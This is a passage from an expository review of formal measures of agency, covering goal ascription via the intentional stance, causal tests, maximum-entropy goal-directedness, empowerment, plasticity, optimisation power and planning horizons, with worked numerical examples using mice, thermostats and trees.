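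Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure correctly identifies every decision and utility if, among other assumptions, agents choose optimally after every change and the experimenter can impose any deterministic relationship between a variable and its causes. A real rat will not always choose optimally, and an experimenter can rarely impose every such relationship outside a simulation. Without the stronger assumptions, the procedure may find decisions where there are none.

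The system must also be able to find out about the change. The mouse might learn about the new ice over many trials, so the result depends on how much learning the experimenter allows. By this definition, a thermostat alone is not an agent, because it doesn't adapt. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will switch the cooler on when the room is cold and leave it on as the room gets colder. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They treat a program trained by reinforcement learning the same way. The training process would produce a different policy in a different environment, but a frozen policy generally would not change.

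Including the design process in the system helps explain why simple devices look purposeful, but it also makes the criterion for agency very easy to meet. A carpenter would have built a chair differently if people sat differently, so the chair and carpenter together also count as an agent, but only because the carpenter is one. The wider system helps predict which thermostats a manufacturer will build next year, but knowing that a thermostat already on the wall cannot adapt is more useful for predicting what it will do tonight.

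Another difficulty is that the modeller decides what counts as a "mechanism". MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, point out that the mouse example can be drawn with or without separate mechanism variables, although both models describe essentially the same causes. The procedure finds an agent only in the model with these variables, so its verdict can also depend on the choice of frame in this way.

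### Goals as the best explanation

The philosopher Daniel Dennett took an approach that does not require anyone to intervene. He distinguished several strategies for predicting what a system will do. In the *physical stance*, we use the laws of physics and what we know about the system's construction. In the *intentional stance*, we treat the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and work out what such an agent would do. On Dennett's view, we may treat something as having goals when that helps us predict it.

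Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, illustrate this with a few of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws directly predict that a falling stone follows a parabola, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain the shape of its path. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The intentional stance works much better for a program that plays the board game Go. A mechanical description of AlphaGo's neural network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal. This is true even when the network picks its moves without searching ahead.

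Orseau and colleagues turn the comparison into a calculation. They call a system a *device* if the observer describes it by a direct mapping from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* if the observer describes it by the goal it pursues. Each description gives a probability to the behaviour that the observer has seen. If the observer considers the two equally likely beforehand, the probability that the system is an agent is

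P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g is the probability of the behaviour averaged over all the goals under consideration, and M_d is its probability averaged over all the devices.

Suppose a system faces eight two-way choices, each in a different situation, and every choice it makes leads towards the same one of four possible goals, a red balloon. The device hypothesis is that the system uses a lookup table with one entry per situation. The observer knows nothing about the entries beforehand, so each choice has a probability of 1/2, and all eight have a probability of (1/2)⁸, or about 0.0039. The agent hypothesis is that the system pursues one of the four goals, each equally likely, and takes the right option 90% of the time. If the goal is the red balloon, the eight choices have a probability of 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. That goal alone contributes 0.25 × 0.43, or about 0.108,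 to the probability of the choices under the agent hypothesis, and the other three can only add to this. The choices therefore favour the agent hypothesis by at least 0.108 to 0.0039, or about 28 to 1. An observer who started with even odds should now be over 96% confident that the system is an agent.

The result depends heavily on how varied the situations are. Suppose the system instead faces the same situation eight times and always makes the same choice, and only the red balloon lies in that direction. An observer who has seen a device make a choice once has reason to expect it again. In Orseau and colleagues' version of the calculation, the successive choices have probabilities 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on up to 8/9, which multiply to 1/9, or about 0.111. The goal-seeker's figure is still about 0.108, so the behaviour now favours neither hypothesis. A thermostat is in roughly this position,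 since it encounters only two situations, too cold and warm enough.

Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to its last move and to whatever was directly in front of it. An agent headed for one of the balloons, with some errors. The table scores each hypothesis by the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the observed path, so a lower score means a better explanation.

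| Behaviour of the triangle | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heads for one balloon, then turns to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

An agent can be recognised even when it acts inefficiently. The direct route to the magenta balloon favours the agent hypothesis by about 940 to 1, while the roundabout route to the blue balloon favours it by nearly 100,000 to 1. The roundabout route is stronger evidence because the path is longer and a simple device would rarely reach the blue balloon at all.

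The score for the triangle that changed its target depends heavily on what the observer assumes about agents. It is 30.3 if the observer assumes that agents occasionally switch goals. If the observer assumes that an agent keeps a single goal throughout, the score rises to 92.1 and the device hypothesis becomes the better explanation.

The choice of devices matters just as much. The devices in this experiment had no record of where they were on the grid. A device with a stored direction for every square could follow the direct route perfectly. It would still incur a penalty for all those entries, but the penalty for a compact rule such as "turn towards anything red" might be very small.

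One could try to avoid such choices by considering every possible program and halving its prior probability for each additional bit of length. But Orseau and colleagues point out that some of these programs contain a planner, so one can redescribe any agent as a device by adding a fixed number of bits, and no amount of behaviour can raise the odds of agency beyond the limit this sets. Penalising slow programs weakens the effect but may favour agents too much, because the penalty counts the time a device spends planning but not the time an agent does. They suggest compensating with a heavier penalty on complicated goals. This may work in practice, but it shows that the resulting probability depends on the observer's assumptions. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call their definition of agency relative.

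Kenton and colleagues have two objections to the method. First, when a system makes only one simple choice, a description of its goal can't be shorter than a description of the choice. Second, because the method uses only data on what a system actually does, it may classify the rock in the pipe as an agent, since the rock's behaviour is exactly right for reducing the flow. An observer could answer the second objection by collecting more data, including what the rock does in wider pipes, but that amounts to accepting that the evidence should include interventions.

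### Degrees of goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues replaced the choice between agent and device with a continuous measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. It measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

The calculation begins with a goal, expressed as a utility function, which gives a number to each outcome. For every average level of utility that the system could achieve, one finds the policy that achieves that level and is otherwise as random as possible. This gives a range of model policies, from a perfectly competent pursuer of the goal through a random one to a perfectly competent avoider of it. The randomness ensures that the models assume nothing about the system except its goal and its competence. One then picks the model that best predicts the actual choices. The score is

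MEG = E[ log π_model(choice) − log(1/n) ]

where n is the number of options and E is the average over the system's actual behaviour. For a series of choices, one adds up the scores.

MacDermott and colleagues also use the example of a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The model that best predicts the mouse gives an 80% probability to it going towards the cheese. The average logarithm of the probability this model gives to the mouse's actual moves is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. For random guessing, the figure is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference between the two, −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a two-way choice, and one that moves at random scores 0.

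The score does not depend on the units of utility, and it is always zero for an outcome the system cannot affect. A mouse that reliably avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, which is reasonable if the purpose is to find out whether the mouse's success or failure is an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that anyone who dislikes this result can give such a mouse a negative score instead.

When the goal is unknown, researchers can search through a set of possible utility functions and take the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tested both this method and the version for a known goal in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, with a cliff along the top row and a wind that sometimes pushed the system towards it. As they made the policy more random, both scores fell towards zero. They then enlarged the target area from one square to four, which made the task easier. The score for the known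 goal fell, because reaching an easy target is weak evidence of trying to reach it. The score for an unknown goal stayed high, because the best policy always headed for the nearest of the target squares and so looked like an attempt to reach the nearest ones in particular.

This is a sensible way to treat evidence, but it makes the score depend on more than the system itself. A skilled person doing an easy job scores lower than the same person doing a hard one. MacDermott and colleagues describe the measure as the evidence that a set of variables provides about goal-directedness, and warn that a low score may only mean that someone measured the wrong variables. The score also depends on which situations the system usually encounters. Two policies that would act identically in every situation except the first can receive very different scores, because their first moves can lead them into different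 situations.

### Beliefs in the machinery

Dennett's test concerns predicting a system's behavior from the outside. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, assume we know everything about how a machine works, and ask when we can consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs. A *POMDP*, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of a decision problem in which the true state of the world is hidden. It specifies how actions change the hidden state, what the system observes as a result, and what reward it gets.

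Biehl and Virgo require each internal state of the machine to map to a belief, which is a set of probabilities for the hidden states. When the machine receives an input, its new internal state must map to the belief that Bayes' rule would give. In each state, the machine's output must be the best action for the corresponding belief. They call the combination of the machine and the decision problem an agent.

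Biehl and Virgo give the example of a machine whose internal state is a single number between 0 and 1. It outputs action 1 if the number is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise, and each input changes the number according to a formula. They interpret the number as the probability that the world is in the first of two hidden states, so 0 represents certainty that it is in the second. At 0, the machine takes action 1, which in their decision problem leaves the world equally likely to be in either state. An input of 1 then has a probability of 1/5 in the first state and 3/5 in the second. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the first state after that input is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25. The machine's formula also changes 0 to 0.25, although it is defined without reference to hidden states or probabilities.

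The hidden states don't have to exist. Biehl and Virgo require the beliefs only to be consistent with one another, not correct, so a machine that acts perfectly on a false picture of the world still qualifies. A mistaken belief like that of the person looking for milk that has run out therefore doesn't rule out agency. But the definition requires exact reasoning and optimal action, which excludes any system that only approximates them, probably including every animal. Biehl and Virgo say they chose these conditions to make the definition precise, not because they are realistic, and that other choices would lead to other notions of agent.

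### Whether anything can have a goal

All these methods face the objection that one can ascribe a goal to almost anything. McGregor and colleagues make this precise for systems described only by their inputs and outputs. They represent a combination of beliefs and a goal by an imaginary environment in which a "success" may occur, and count the ascription as permissible if the system's policy maximizes the probability of at least one success. They show that every system has a permissible ascription. This ascription can be trivial, as when success is impossible whatever the system does and the reward is therefore always zero.

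Trivial cases remain even if the goal is required to determine the behaviour, so that only one policy is best. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* that the systems that meet this stricter requirement are exactly the deterministic ones, those that never choose at random. This is nearly the reverse of what a definition of agency should give, since the requirement includes a clock, whose goal would be something like moving its hands in just the way it moves them, but excludes a rat that occasionally hesitates at random.

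The result changes if the system has limited abilities. Suppose a driver has to take the second of two identical exits but cannot remember whether she has already passed one. If she always turns off, she takes the first exit, and if she never turns off, she misses both. If she turns off with a probability of one half at each exit, she takes the second a quarter of the time, which is the best she can do. Some random behaviour is therefore uniquely suited to a goal, given the system's limits, so the random tumbles of *E. coli* are not by themselves a reason to deny that it has a goal.

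McGregor and colleagues doubt that one can distinguish agents from non-agents in principle by asking whether their behaviour is optimal for some task, but they still think it is worth understanding how even a thermostat behaves as if it were an agent. Others respond by restricting which goals count. MacDermott and colleagues observe that every deterministic policy is perfectly directed at producing its own actions, so they recommend measuring goals only over variables other than the actions, such as the position of the mouse. The clock's supposed goal then disappears unless its hands affect something else. Orseau and colleagues penalise complicated goals. Kenton and colleagues require the system to adapt, which a clock doesn't do.

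These restrictions are reasonable, and they weaken the objection considerably. If a simple goal, specified beforehand, predicts what a system does in new situations, that is good evidence of goal-directedness, because most systems would fail the test. Merely finding some goal that fits the system's behaviour is almost no evidence. The restrictions still need justifying case by case. Leaving out a system's own actions makes sense for a clock but might be a mistake for a dancer, whose goal may be to move in a certain way.

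### The same behaviour from different causes

Another objection is that tests for goal-directedness should examine how a system produces its behaviour rather than the behaviour itself. Kenton and colleagues cite a proposal by Richard Ngo (2020), on which a goal-directed system has self-awareness, planning, consequentialism (choosing plans by their outcomes), scale, coherence and flexibility. Most of these concern how a system arrives at its behaviour. Two systems can behave alike for different reasons, as the two vacuum cleaners did until moving carried a penalty. Predicting what each will do in an unfamiliar situation requires knowing those reasons.

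The intentional stance is also less useful for unfamiliar systems. We predict cats easily because we already know what cats tend to want. In the example of the eight choices, the observer needed a list of four possible goals to begin the calculation. Nobody has such a list for a large neural network. If a system often fails to reach a supposed goal, its behaviour alone may not show whether it is incompetent or has a different goal.

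A defender of behavioural tests can reply that different causes usually produce different behaviour in some situation. In a devaluation experiment, a rat that wants the food and a rat that presses a lever out of habit press at the same rate until the food makes them ill. Afterwards, the first rat presses less while the second keeps pressing, so the experimenter can distinguish them from behaviour alone. This difference may not show that one rat plans and the other acts on stored values, since passing the test requires only that behaviour depends in the right way on the value of the outcome.

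This reply does not cover a lookup table large enough to contain the right response to every change an experimenter might make. But such a table would be enormous, as it was even for the two-square vacuum world, and someone or something would have to fill it in correctly. Kenton and colleagues would look for the goal-directedness in whatever process did that. If a planner had filled in the table, changing the planner's world before it did so would have changed the entries.

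Looking inside a system for goals is also difficult, because it is hard to say what counts as an explicitly represented goal in a human brain, let alone in a neural network. Biehl and Virgo's method assumes complete knowledge of a machine's internal workings but still requires an interpretation, and McGregor and colleagues say that such interpretations are not unique when they exist. MacDermott and colleagues agree that knowing a network's algorithm could reveal which goals will persist in new conditions, but in 2024 they considered behavioural methods more practical. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) combines the approaches by examining a policy's internals while still relying on the intentional stance.

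Intervening on behaviour can show that a system responds to a particular outcome without anyone having to define representation. Evidence about the mechanism is most useful when experimenters cannot create the relevant conditions, for instance because they would be dangerous or because the system has not yet encountered them.

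## Control of future states

Another proposed criterion for agency is having some control over the future. This takes more than having a goal, since someone pushing at a locked door has a goal but cannot bring it about. Control can be measured by what a system could bring about (its capacity) or by what it does bring about (its achievement). These can differ. A sleeping lifeguard has the capacity to save a swimmer but achieves nothing, while a landslide can bury a village even though it could not have done otherwise.

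### Empowerment

In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, proposed a measure of capacity that they called *empowerment*. They treat the path from a system's actions to its later observations as a communication channel, like a telephone line, and ask how much information the system could send to itself along it:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; O)

Here A is the action, O is the observation that follows, and p(a) is the probability of choosing each action. I(A; O) is the *mutual information*, the average number of bits the observation provides about the action. It equals the uncertainty about the observation before one knows the action minus the uncertainty after. The maximum ranges over every possible p(a), so the result does not depend on how the system actually chooses.

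A system with a hundred actions that all lead to the same observation has zero empowerment. One that can reliably produce either of two observations has one bit. Noise reduces empowerment. A mouse on an icy floor that slips the wrong way a quarter of the time has about 0.19 bits if it can see where it is. If it slips three quarters of the time, it still has 0.19 bits, because it could aim the other way. If it slips half the time, its choice makes no difference and its empowerment is zero.

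Many effects take time to appear, so Klyubin and colleagues also define *n-step empowerment*, where A is a sequence of n actions fixed in advance and O is the observation after the last one. If each sequence has only one possible result, n-step empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different observations the system can reach (Salge, Glackin and Polani, *Empowerment*, 2013).

Suppose a robot on an endless grid observes its position and, at each step, can move one square in any of four directions or stay where it is. After n steps it can be in any of 2n² + 2n + 1 squares. In a long corridor one square wide, it can be in only 2n + 1.

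| Steps | Squares in reach, open grid | Empowerment (bits) | Squares in reach, corridor | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.32 | 3 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 13 | 3.70 | 5 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 25 | 4.64 | 7 | 2.81 |

Klyubin and colleagues then put a box on the open grid. Without the box, the robot can reach 61 squares in five steps, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits. A box that cannot move blocks some routes and lowers empowerment near it, to as little as 5.86 bits. A box that the robot can push raises empowerment to as much as 7.79 bits, because the robot can finish in the same square with the box in different places. But if the robot can push the box and not see it, its empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, although its actions change the world just as much.

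Empowerment therefore measures only the control that a system can perceive. A companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, *Empowerment*, defends this restriction with the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives any result, directly or indirectly, they will never know about this control. That is a good reason to leave such control out of a measure meant to guide the patient's own behaviour, but a weaker reason to leave it out of a definition of agency. Someone who plants an oak for their grandchildren and dies before it matures affects the world fifty years later, but their fifty-year empowerment does not include this effect.

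Empowerment also depends on the number of steps. Over one step, a robot in the middle of a cell three squares wide has the same empowerment as one in an open field. In a maze of 100 squares, ten-step empowerment ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits and was generally higher in squares that were closer, on average, to the rest of the maze. Salge and colleagues point out that over 100 steps the robot could get from any square to any other, so every square would have the same score, 6.64 bits. A robot that remembered all its past actions would also have the same score everywhere, since each sequence of actions would leave it with a different memory. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because no situation offers an all-powerful being more options than another.

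### The same capacity with a different controller

The empowerment formula covers every possible way of choosing actions, so its result depends on a body and its situation, not on what controls the body. For example, removing a car's driver doesn't change the number of places the car could be driven to in ten minutes. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats empowerment as a property of the interface between a system and its environment. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) similarly describes the maximising choice of actions as a way to score a state, not a prediction of what a person will do.

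This problem arises when someone uses empowerment to measure how much of an agent a system is, not in the original proposal. Klyubin and colleagues wanted a general guide to behaviour for systems without a specific task, and they advised keeping one's options open, other things being equal.

Drawing on Davidson, Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, define agency by three conditions. *Intentionality* requires a system to base its actions on its own beliefs, desires or plans. *Rationality* requires its decisions to follow from its understanding of the world, and *explainability* requires that an observer can trace its actions causally to these internal states. They then propose empowerment as a way to measure agency and try it out on a simulated T-shaped maze.

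The simulated system is like a mouse in a T-shaped maze. One end of the crossbar has cheese and the other has an electric shock, and a coin toss decides which is on the left. The mouse makes two moves, and can go left, right, or down to a cue that shows where the cheese is. If it enters the left or right arm first, it is trapped there and will observe the same thing again on its second move. The mouse looks only one step ahead, but it chooses actions by their expected free energy, a score that takes into account information as well as preferred outcomes. It therefore goes to the cue first and then to the cheese.

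Wilson and colleagues calculate the mouse's one-step empowerment at three points:

- At the start it is 1 bit. Going left and going right both give an even chance of cheese or shock, so they count as one action, and the cue is the other.
- In a trap it is 0 bits, because every action leads to the same observation.
- After the cue it is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. The mouse now knows which arm leads to cheese and which to a shock, so all three actions have distinct results.

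The mouse's empowerment increases after the cue even though the maze has not changed. The mouse gains control by learning something, much as a person gains control of a door by learning which key opens it. Wilson and colleagues calculate *subjective* empowerment, which uses the system's own beliefs about what its actions will do, and distinguish it from *objective* empowerment, which uses the true probabilities. In this simulation they set the mouse's beliefs to the true probabilities, so the two measures are equal.

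Wilson and colleagues misleadingly describe the three scores as intermediate-, low- and high-agency "phenotypes". A phenotype is normally a trait of an organism, but these scores apply to three situations the same mouse could be in. Walking into a trap does not obviously make the mouse less of an agent by Wilson and colleagues' own definition. It can still have beliefs and desires, and an observer can still explain how it got into the trap.

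They also distinguish *potential* empowerment, which allows every possible choice, from *actual* empowerment, which allows only the choices that fit the system's preferences. A footballer can usually send the ball in many directions, but in front of an open goal, a player who wants to score has only one option. Wilson and colleagues remark that a mouse that loves cheese would always have zero actual empowerment, because it will always go to the cue and then to the cheese. They consider actual empowerment too narrow for their purposes and report potential empowerment.

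Neither version works well as a measure of agency. Potential empowerment gives the same score to two mice that read the cue, even if one then always gets the cheese and the other moves at random. Actual empowerment ranks the random mouse higher. Maximising empowerment is also an unreliable way to get what one wants. Salge and colleagues warn that it leads a system away from any goal that leaves it with few options. If the T-maze task continued beyond two moves, a mouse that cared only about its empowerment would stay at the cue and never eat, because the cheese is in a trap.

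Empowerment also depends on which observations are counted. In the standard software version of this maze, the mouse observes its position, its reward and the cue separately, which gives 24 possible combinations. Each action then leads to different combinations, so empowerment is already at its maximum before the mouse has learned anything. Wilson and colleagues designed a smaller maze to avoid this. They suggest counting only observations that the system has preferences about, which is sensible but requires knowing those preferences before measuring the system's empowerment.

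Capacity is more plausibly a necessary condition for control than a measure of agency. If nothing a system could do would affect what happens, it controls nothing, however clever it is.

### Influence from world to system

A system that affects its surroundings but never responds to them is a poor candidate for agency too. A sprinkler on a timer wets the lawn whether or not it is raining. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, measure responsiveness with a quantity they call *plasticity*, which is how much a system's observations can influence its actions:

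plasticity = max over environments of I(O → A)

The arrow indicates *directed information*. At each step, this measures how much the observations so far help predict the next action, beyond what the system's earlier actions already predict. It separates the world's influence on the system from the system's influence on the world. The sprinkler has a plasticity of zero.

The main result of Abel and colleagues is that a system's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and its empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. A system turns a history of observations and actions into a new action, and an environment turns such a history into a new observation, so swapping the labels "action" and "observation" turns one into the other. If Alice and Bob play poker, Alice's moves are Bob's observations, and her influence on him is his susceptibility to her. They add that a player with more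 chips has more possible bets and is therefore more empowered.

A system's empowerment and plasticity also provably limit each other. Their sum over the same period cannot exceed a fixed number of bits, which depends on how many actions and observations are possible. For example, consider a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lamp and a lever. In the first room the lever does nothing and a coin toss decides whether the lamp is on. The lever's control over the lamp gradually increases along the row and is complete in the last room. The mouse learns most from the lamp in the first room, where it has no control, and nothing new from the lamp in the last room, where it has full control. A system can still alternate between learning and controlling, since the limit applies only within a single period.

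Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero. This criterion excludes the sprinkler and a weather station that responds to the wind but affects nothing it measures. A thermostat seems to meet it, because the temperature affects its switch and its switch affects the temperature.

Abel and colleagues note that plasticity is always zero in a deterministic environment, where the same history always leads to the same observation. A chess program playing a deterministic opponent therefore has zero plasticity, however well it plays, because its own earlier moves determine everything it observes. Abel and colleagues reply that such a world could not have gone differently, so the system has nothing to respond to, and that a version of the measure based on a system's limited memory would avoid the result. They may be right,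 but it is strange for a chess program to become an agent when its opponent starts choosing moves at random.

By the same symmetry, a system that never chooses at random has zero empowerment if one counts only its actual policy. This excludes the mouse that always goes for the cheese, and it would also exclude an ordinary thermostat. The thermostat passes if one counts every policy it could have had. McGregor and colleagues found that only deterministic systems pass a test that requires a goal to determine behaviour uniquely. Actual empowerment excludes exactly those systems, so a theory of agency could not use both tests.

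### Hitting a small target

Measures of achievement look at what happened, or at what reliably happens, instead of what could have happened. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky starts with a ranking of outcomes from best to worst and a way of measuring how large each set of outcomes is. With a finite number of outcomes, one can simply count them:

optimisation power = log₂ (number of all outcomes / number of outcomes at least as good as the actual one)

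If the result is as good as the best 1 in 1,024 possible outcomes, the optimisation power is 10 bits. In the T-maze, cheese is the better of two final outcomes, so getting it counts as 1 bit and getting the shock counts as 0. A mouse that guesses averages half a bit, while one that reads the cue gets 1 bit every time. Unlike empowerment, this measure gives a higher score to the mouse that knows what it wants. A single success is weak evidence, since the guessing mouse also gets the full bit half the time.

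As when ascribing goals, the ranking of outcomes has to be fixed in advance. A ranking chosen afterwards could give the pieces of a broken vase an enormous score for landing exactly where they did. Empowerment avoids this problem because it does not refer to goals, but for the same reason it cannot be used to distinguish success from failure.

A measure of control should also account for what would have happened anyway. Suppose ten coins lie on a table and the best outcome is for all of them to show heads. Only one of the 1,024 arrangements achieves this, so someone who turns them all to heads scores 10 bits, but so does someone who walks past a table where they already show heads. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review of such measures, includes a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the system does nothing or takes some standard action. The passer-by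 achieves nothing relative to this default.

In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint defines an optimising system as a physical process in which some part of the world predictably moves towards a small set of target configurations. It must do so from a wide range of starting points, which he calls the basin, and despite disturbances along the way, so reaching the target by luck does not count. The definition applies to the whole process, such as a builder together with a house and its materials, and does not pick out one part as the optimiser.

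MacDermott and colleagues recommend leaving a system's own actions out of its possible goals. John Wentworth goes further with his idea of optimisation at a distance, and suggests that we call something an agent only if it optimises things far away from itself. "Far" means that many steps of cause and effect lie between the action and the result, as they do between sending out invitations and the party.

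He argues that every system trivially optimises something nearby, but not every system's actions serve something distant. This is his reply to the objection that any distant goal is equivalent to a nearby one, since each action can be scored by how well it serves the distant goal. The equivalence does not hold in reverse. He also argues that things far apart affect each other only through a small amount of information. A person's skin and hair collide with countless air molecules, but at a distance little of this matters beyond a few quantities such as temperature. Exactly where one draws the boundary of the person is therefore less important.

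Optimisation at a distance is a promising answer to the problem of boundaries, though Wentworth presented it without proving that some systems do it and others do not. The number of intermediate steps also depends on how finely the modeller divides the process, so "far" needs a standard that does not depend on the modeller.

### A ball, a thermostat and a tree

A ball rolling into a valley meets Flint's definition. It ends up at the bottom from almost anywhere on the slopes, even if someone nudges it on the way. If it could have stopped in any of 1,024 equally large places and only one is the lowest, it exerts 10 bits of optimisation power by simple counting. Compared with what would have happened by default, it exerts none, because rolling down is the default.

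The ball can be excluded because the shape of the valley mostly determines where it stops. If someone digs a hole halfway down, the ball will stop in it, even though the valley floor is lower. The ball also fails Wentworth's test, because it moves only itself to a target. Obeying the laws of physics is not a good reason to exclude it, since everything else obeys them too. A reader's comment headed *measuring optimization power* points out that a program that plays provably perfect draughts is as deterministic as water running downhill.

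A thermostat in a heated house does better. The house returns to about 20 degrees from a wide range of temperatures, even after someone opens a window for a while. Suppose that without the thermostat the temperature would be equally likely to fall in any of 32 half-degree bands between 8 and 24 degrees. Keeping it in the right band then counts as 5 bits, both by simple counting and compared with the default. This is less than the ball's 10 bits by counting, but the thermostat causes this result, since the temperature would follow the weather without it. The thermostat also acts on something outside itself, through a boiler, radiators and the air in the room, though this chain is short compared with planning a party.

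A growing tree is the most impressive of the three by Flint's definition. It takes carbon from the air and water from the soil and arranges them into roots, wood and leaves, and it often grows new branches when it loses old ones. Its basin has limits, since a seed on bare rock will die, but its optimisation power is very large because only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of the same atoms are trees. This remains true after allowing for the default, since the atoms would almost certainly not have formed a tree without the seed.

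Whether the tree optimises at a distance depends partly on where we draw its boundary. If we draw it around the seed, the mature tree is a distant result, but if we draw it around the growing tree, the tree mostly optimises itself. Its offspring are distant either way. An oak that grows towards the light at the age of ten will produce more acorns at sixty, and some of those acorns will become trees after it has died. Natural selection has favoured growth with these effects, but the oak does not work them out in advance.

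## What a planning horizon is and how it is measured

A "long horizon" can mean that a system affects the distant future or that it plans many steps ahead. An oak can affect what happens decades from now without planning. A route planner plans hundreds of junctions ahead, but someone else does the driving.

David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* defines the planning horizon as how far ahead in time an agent plans, and divides agents into four kinds:

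- A *non-planning* agent does not consider the future when it decides what to do. Thermostats and bacteria would belong here.
- A *finite horizon* planner looks a fixed number of stages ahead. A doctor who has time for one test before treating a patient plans for two stages. A planner that looks only one step ahead is *greedy* or *myopic*.
- An *indefinite horizon* planner looks a limited number of steps ahead, but nothing fixes the number beforehand. A route planner stops when it gets to the destination, however many junctions that takes.
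- An *infinite horizon* planner plans to go on forever. The textbook's example is the part of a legged robot that keeps it from falling over.

The robot is an odd example because it might stay upright by following a simple rule that corrects its current tilt, without looking ahead at all. "Infinite" describes how long the job lasts, which is little evidence of how far ahead the robot looks. The textbook's dog, which turns and runs to its owner when called, raises a similar doubt. It may be acting for a reward a few seconds away, or it may come only because coming has been rewarded before.

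### Three meanings of "horizon"

*Lookahead depth* is the number of future steps a planner works through before it acts. The *discount horizon* measures how quickly the weight a system gives to rewards falls as they get further away in time. *Reach* is how far into the future a system's behaviour reliably brings about outcomes, whatever mechanism produces that behaviour.

The discount horizon comes from reinforcement learning, where each step of delay usually multiplies the weight of a reward by a factor γ. If γ is 0.9, one unit of reward is worth 0.9 after one step and 0.81 after two. One unit at every step forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Ten steps of reward without discounting would be worth the same, so people say the system has a horizon of 10 steps.

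A reward loses the same 10% of its value with each step of delay, however, so the ten-step horizon is not a cutoff. Suppose the system can have 1 unit now or 10 units after *k* steps. The later reward is worth 10 × 0.9^k, which is 3.49 after 10 steps, 1.09 after 21 steps and 0.98 after 22 steps. The system therefore prefers to wait for any delay up to 21 steps, more than twice its horizon. For 1,000 units, it would wait up to 65 steps.

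*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) uses "discount factor" and "planning horizon" interchangeably, and notes that programs that search ahead usually convert γ into a search depth of 1/(1 − γ). This conversion is convenient, but it can change what a system chooses. If the 10 units are 15 steps away, they are worth 2.06 to a system with a γ of 0.9, which is more than the 1 unit. But if the system searches only 10 steps ahead, the depth given by the formula, it will miss them and take the 1 unit.

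An agent can choose a larger, later reward without a long search. Suppose two mice, both with a discount factor γ of 0.9, are at a fork in a maze. One crumb is just to the left, and ten crumbs are at the end of a 15-step corridor to the right. The first mouse has a world model, works through all 15 steps and goes right. The second mouse is model-free. Over many runs through the maze, it has stored a value for each move and repeatedly adjusted it towards the value of what came next. At first only the last step of the corridor gained value, then the step before it, and so on back to the fork. The stored values at the fork are now about 2.06 for right and 1 for left, so the second mouse also goes right, without looking ahead.

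The mice differ when someone moves the reward. Suppose an experimenter carries each mouse to the end of the corridor and lets it find that the crumbs have gone. The first mouse updates its model and goes left the next time it reaches the fork. The second still has a stored value of 2.06 for going right, so it goes right. If it adjusts each value using only the next one along the route, the drop in value moves back one step per trip, and the value at the fork starts to fall on the fifteenth trip. Some model-free methods can update the values along the whole route after one trip, but the mouse still has to make that trip.

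| System | Lookahead depth | Discount horizon | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse that searches | 15 steps | 10 steps | 15 steps |
| Model-free mouse | 0 | 10 steps | 15 steps |
| Route planner that nobody follows | hundreds of junctions | none | none |
| Oak | 0 | none | decades |

### Telling planners from habit learners

Edward Tolman's experiments on *latent learning* relied on this difference long before anyone described it in terms of models and stored values. In one that he published with Charles Honzik in 1930, hungry rats explored a maze for ten days without finding any food. On the eleventh day there was food at the end, and by the next day the rats made about as few wrong turns as rats that had found food there all along. A model-free learner would have had no rewards to build values from during the first ten days, so it should have needed many more trips. The rats had apparently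 learned the layout of the maze and could use it once they had a reason to.

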